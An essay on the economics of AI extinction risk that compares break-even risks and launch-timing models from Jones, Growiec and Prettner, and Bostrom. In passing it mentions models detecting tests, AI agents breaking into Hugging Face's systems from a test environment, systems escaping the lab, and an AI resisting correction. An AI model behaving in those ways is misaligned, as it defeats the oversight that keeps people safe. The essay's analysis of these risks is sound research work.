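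People with the same gamma can also disagree because their incomes differ. When gamma is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, so they should want the AI turned on even at a yearly risk of nearly 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and should reject even a yearly risk of 1%.

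### Why longer life matters more than wealth

In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at the moment people start using the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. He then calculates the break-even risk for several kinds of success:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
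| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is 2, infinite wealth is hardly worth more than fast growth. A year of life today has a utility of 6 in this model, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually close much of that gap. In the slides, Jones says nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, but people do need more years to enjoy what they already have.

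In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The total value of people's future years rises by a third, even after discounting (giving less weight to years further in the future). That alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, because a 75% chance of a third more value is worth the same as what people have now. Apart from the discounting, extra years don't become less valuable as people get more of them, as extra money does. The model also treats avoiding a death from cancer as a gain equal to the loss from a death caused by AI.

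The 29% figure generously assumes that advanced AI will certainly halve the death rate if it doesn't kill everyone, and that the death rate would never fall without it. If ordinary medicine or safer AI tools would achieve half of that reduction anyway, the same formula gives a break-even risk of about 18%.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

In these models, people can only take a risk or refuse it, but they can also spend money to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger comes within the next two decades, Jones thinks spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the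 risk. In most versions of his model, at least 1% of GDP is worth spending even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year.

He compares this with the COVID pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison also shows that people don't act on the official value of a life. At $10 million per life, a 0.3% risk would have justified spending about $30,000 per person, but 4% of GDP was less than $3,000. Some of the difference can be explained, for example by the fact that COVID mostly killed older people. Still, a spending target based on what Americans did in 2020 would be much lower than one based on the official value.

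The bigger uncertainty is whether spending more would make AI safer. If researchers don't know how to align superintelligence, a budget ten times as large might mostly add researchers without producing a solution.

### A planner who would rarely build it

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much lower break-even risks. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) They imagine a planner deciding for everyone whether to build AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth would explode only if the AI also made the important decisions, because waiting for human managers and politicians would slow it down. So the planner has to give up control without knowing whether the AI is aligned. In their model, a misaligned AI kills everyone at once, while an aligned one raises annual economic growth from 1.75%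 to between 5% and 40%.

The first two columns below show their results for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year. The last column shows the value of a year of life implied by those results.

| Gamma | Break-even risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 |

(The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but 0.28% is the number in its table and the one that follows from the formula.)

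When gamma is 2, this break-even risk is about 4,000 times lower than Jones's 4.9%. Jones chose his numbers to match what Americans are willing to pay to avoid danger. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people would gain almost nothing from more wealth, and those consuming $40,000 a year would value a year of life at nearly $2 billion. Anyone who valued life that highly would never accept the risk of driving to a restaurant. If a year of life were instead worth 6 times annual consumption, the break-even risk would be about 8% with the same growth and discount rates.

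Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is aligned at first but later drifts away from human interests and prevents anyone from correcting it. They fix the chance of immediate misalignment at 0.003% and ask how much additional risk of later failure the planner would accept. When gamma is 2, the planner refuses to build the AI at every growth rate and discount rate they try. But 0.003% is already more than the 0.001% in the table, so this result has the same problem.

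Their planner gets no medical benefits from AI, only consumption. That makes the comparison especially unfavorable to developers, whose main promise is to cure diseases. On the other hand, Jones leaves out the real danger of delayed failure, since he assumes that anyone who survives the start is safe from AI afterward.

The results for a gamma of 1 also depend heavily on the discount rate. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, a planner with logarithmic utility would build an AI that was certain to kill everyone after 42 years. The planner values a year that far away only 28% as much as this one, and judges that four decades of great wealth make up for losing all the years after. Most people would probably see this as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

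### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses the surgery will die of the disease. Likewise, if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone alive today will eventually die, mostly of diseases it might be able to cure.

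Bostrom begins by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success raised the 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

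These figures treat a year in the distant future as being just as valuable as next year. Bostrom also considers discounting later years by 3% a year, which makes a big difference to the choice between launching now and never launching:

| Years left if AI goes well | Break-even risk without discounting | Break-even risk with 3% discounting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 115 | 65% | 30% |
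| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |

The middle row is roughly what Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would mean for the average person. The discounted figures follow from Bostrom's formula, though he uses it to decide when to launch rather than whether to launch at all.

People may also value additional years less when they already expect many. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would flip a coin that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, even though refusing would give them the same life expectancy. He allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, taken from studies in health economics. Without discounting, that lowers the 97% to about 93% and the 33% to about 26%. But those studies covered lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how much people would value their 900th year.

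### How long to wait

This kind of break-even risk compares launching now with never launching, an option few people on either side want. A patient who would rather have surgery now than never might still be better off waiting for a more skillful surgeon.

The following example simplifies Bostrom's timing model and does not appear in his paper. Let *p* be the chance that launching kills everyone, and suppose safety research reduces *p* at a rate *k* per year. A fraction *m* of the people alive die each year from other causes. If success would give survivors extremely long lives, almost all that matters to them is whether they reach that future. Waiting another year improves their chance of surviving the launch by about *k* × *p*. It costs the fraction *m* who die in the meantime, each of whom would have had a 1 − *p* chance of surviving the launch. The best time to launch is when these are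 equal:

*k* × *p* = *m* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = *m* ÷ (*k* + *m*)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by about 10% a year, so *k* is 0.1. The answer then depends on the death rate:

| | *m* = 2.5% | *m* = 0.75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch when the risk falls to | 20% | 7% |
| Wait | About 9 years | About 20 years |
| People alive today who die before the launch | 20% | 14% |
| Chance that someone alive today survives past the launch | 64% | 80% |

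Launching immediately would give everyone a 50% chance of survival, so waiting is better in both cases, even though a 50% risk is far below Bostrom's break-even risk of 97%.

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 years to live. But that rate would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The true rate is now about 0.75%. Most people alive today are unlikely to die soon, so his assumption makes waiting look worse than it is. The true rate would rise as today's population got older, so the best wait is probably somewhat less than 20 years.

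Under the same rule, an 85-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 9% chance of dying within a year, should want the launch almost immediately, while a healthy 20-year-old would do best to wait more than 25 years. Bostrom points out that the poor and the sick also have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favors moving sooner. Older people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may also want an earlier launch to help their grandparents.

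In Bostrom's model, the longest waits before launching advanced AI come from a high initial risk and fairly slow but useful safety progress. If the risk halved every year, it would soon be low enough to launch, and if it barely fell, people would die waiting for an improvement that never came. If the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

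### A short pause before launch

Safety research will probably progress at an uneven rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until a system capable enough to launch exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months, because researchers can study that system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as the easy problems run out, so that each further year of waiting improves safety less.

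Under those assumptions, the best pause often lasts a few months to a few years, after the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely. It can even make sense to develop the system faster to reach the stage where safety research is most productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early and discrediting the idea of pausing, or becoming permanent.

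Bostrom assumes a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amodei agrees that today's models are much more useful to study than those of 2023. But if a model can tell when people are testing it, researchers may learn less from the finished system than Bostrom expects. A pause before deployment also protects people only if the system is harmless while researchers study it. A system that could escape might be dangerous as soon as researchers switch it on in the laboratory, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in a test environment.

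Bostrom also models what happens if nobody knows the initial risk but tests provide clues. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. The tests in his model are crude and can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they still improve the expected result. He says they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

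### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom bases his calculations on the person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but it does no additional harm by preventing later generations from existing. On the impersonal view, the absence of those generations is a further loss.

One critic objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also represent the fraction of humanity that dies. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. The critic added that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the certain killing if you care about future generations at all, because the killing would leave 3% of humanity to have descendants.

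Bostrom replied online that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up and was never meant as an acceptable level of risk, and that his later models take more into account. He also thought that killing people at random might be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers matched. Some would object to the inequality of an outcome where a few people get everything and the rest die, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

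These replies mean that Bostrom need not endorse a 97% risk, but the later models have the same problem. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, his basic timing model recommends launching at a risk of about 32%. Killing a third of humanity to extend the lives of the rest would be monstrous too. Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as a disaster that kills one person in ten, as it would be for a purely selfish person, and admits that many people would reject this assumption.

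For someone who cares about their family's future, human extinction is worse than their own death. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that people can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but nothing insures against extinction. The paradox is that a higher risk of extinction makes people less sure of having a future and therefore more impatient, which gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction.

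Other critics said that existing people care about what happens after they die, so an analysis of their interests should include the future of humanity. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, but that he thinks its implications are worth working out. He added that governments generally give much more weight to current citizens than to people who might live thousands of years from now. That may be true, but a government can favor its current citizens and still care whether anyone is alive in 2200.

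Even a little concern for future generations justifies a longer delay. In the delay example with a death rate of 0.75%, suppose people would lower their own chance of surviving past the launch from 80% to 72% for the sake of later generations. They could then wait about 42 years instead of 20, and the risk of extinction would fall from 7% to about 0.7%.

Someone who takes the impersonal view would use a different number in the rule. If humanity's future could last millions of years, individual deaths during the wait hardly affect its total value, and the main danger of waiting is that something else might wipe us out first. If the yearly chance of that is 0.01%, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.1%. Reaching that level would take 62 years if safety research kept up the same pace.

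The impersonal view does not always favor caution. When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the break-even risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if gamma is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits too. Part of that rise comes from assuming that people keep having children at the same rate, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

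This result depends on having only one chance to get the longer lives. If people could have the same medicine a century later at much lower risk, the delay would take up only a tiny part of a very long future. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced further, and says that calculations like his apply at that point.

### What the risk estimates rest on

Hubinger and just over half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Hinton privately puts it above 50%. The table below shows which decisions would follow from some of the calculations at risks of 10% and 50%.

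| Calculation | Break-even risk | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growiec and Prettner, gamma 1.5 | 0.28% | Don't build | Don't build |
| Jones, gamma 2, wealth only | 4.9% | Don't build | Don't build |
| Jones, gamma 2, half the death rate | 29% | Build | Don't build |
| Bostrom, 60 years of life | 33% | Build | Don't build |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | Build | Build |

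If the risk is 10%, the decision to build advanced AI depends mainly on whether it would help people live longer. If the risk is 50%, only Bostrom's centuries of extra life would justify building it. "Justify" here means that building is better than never building, and waiting may be better still. In the delay example with the real death rate, people should wait about three and a half years if the risk is 10% and about 20 years if it is 50%.

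Hardly any data support the estimates of risk. A heart surgeon can base a 3% death rate on thousands of similar operations, but nobody has launched a superintelligence. The survey measures what researchers believe, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting extinction. Individual estimates are also unstable. Carlsmith's, for example, roughly doubled in 13 months.

The estimates also describe different events. Hubinger's is about everyone dying, while the survey includes futures in which people survive but lose control. Christiano's warning about a takeover doesn't include a probability, and a takeover might leave many people alive. This affects the comparison with Bostrom's 97%, which applies only to extinction. He thinks the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, since it might not kill everybody. His calculation gives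 no weight to the possibility that survivors' lives would be worse than death.

Uncertainty is not a reason to assume the risk is low. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should treat it as about 25% when deciding whether to launch today. They also have a good reason to delay if a year of testing could show which number is closer to the truth.

The benefits are hardly better known than the risks. Jones calls the yearly risks in his first model "completely made up", and the halved death rate is also an assumption. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. Waiting can save a great many lives if the risk falls by 10% a year, but if it isn't falling at all, waiting saves nobody unless people use the time to find a better approach.
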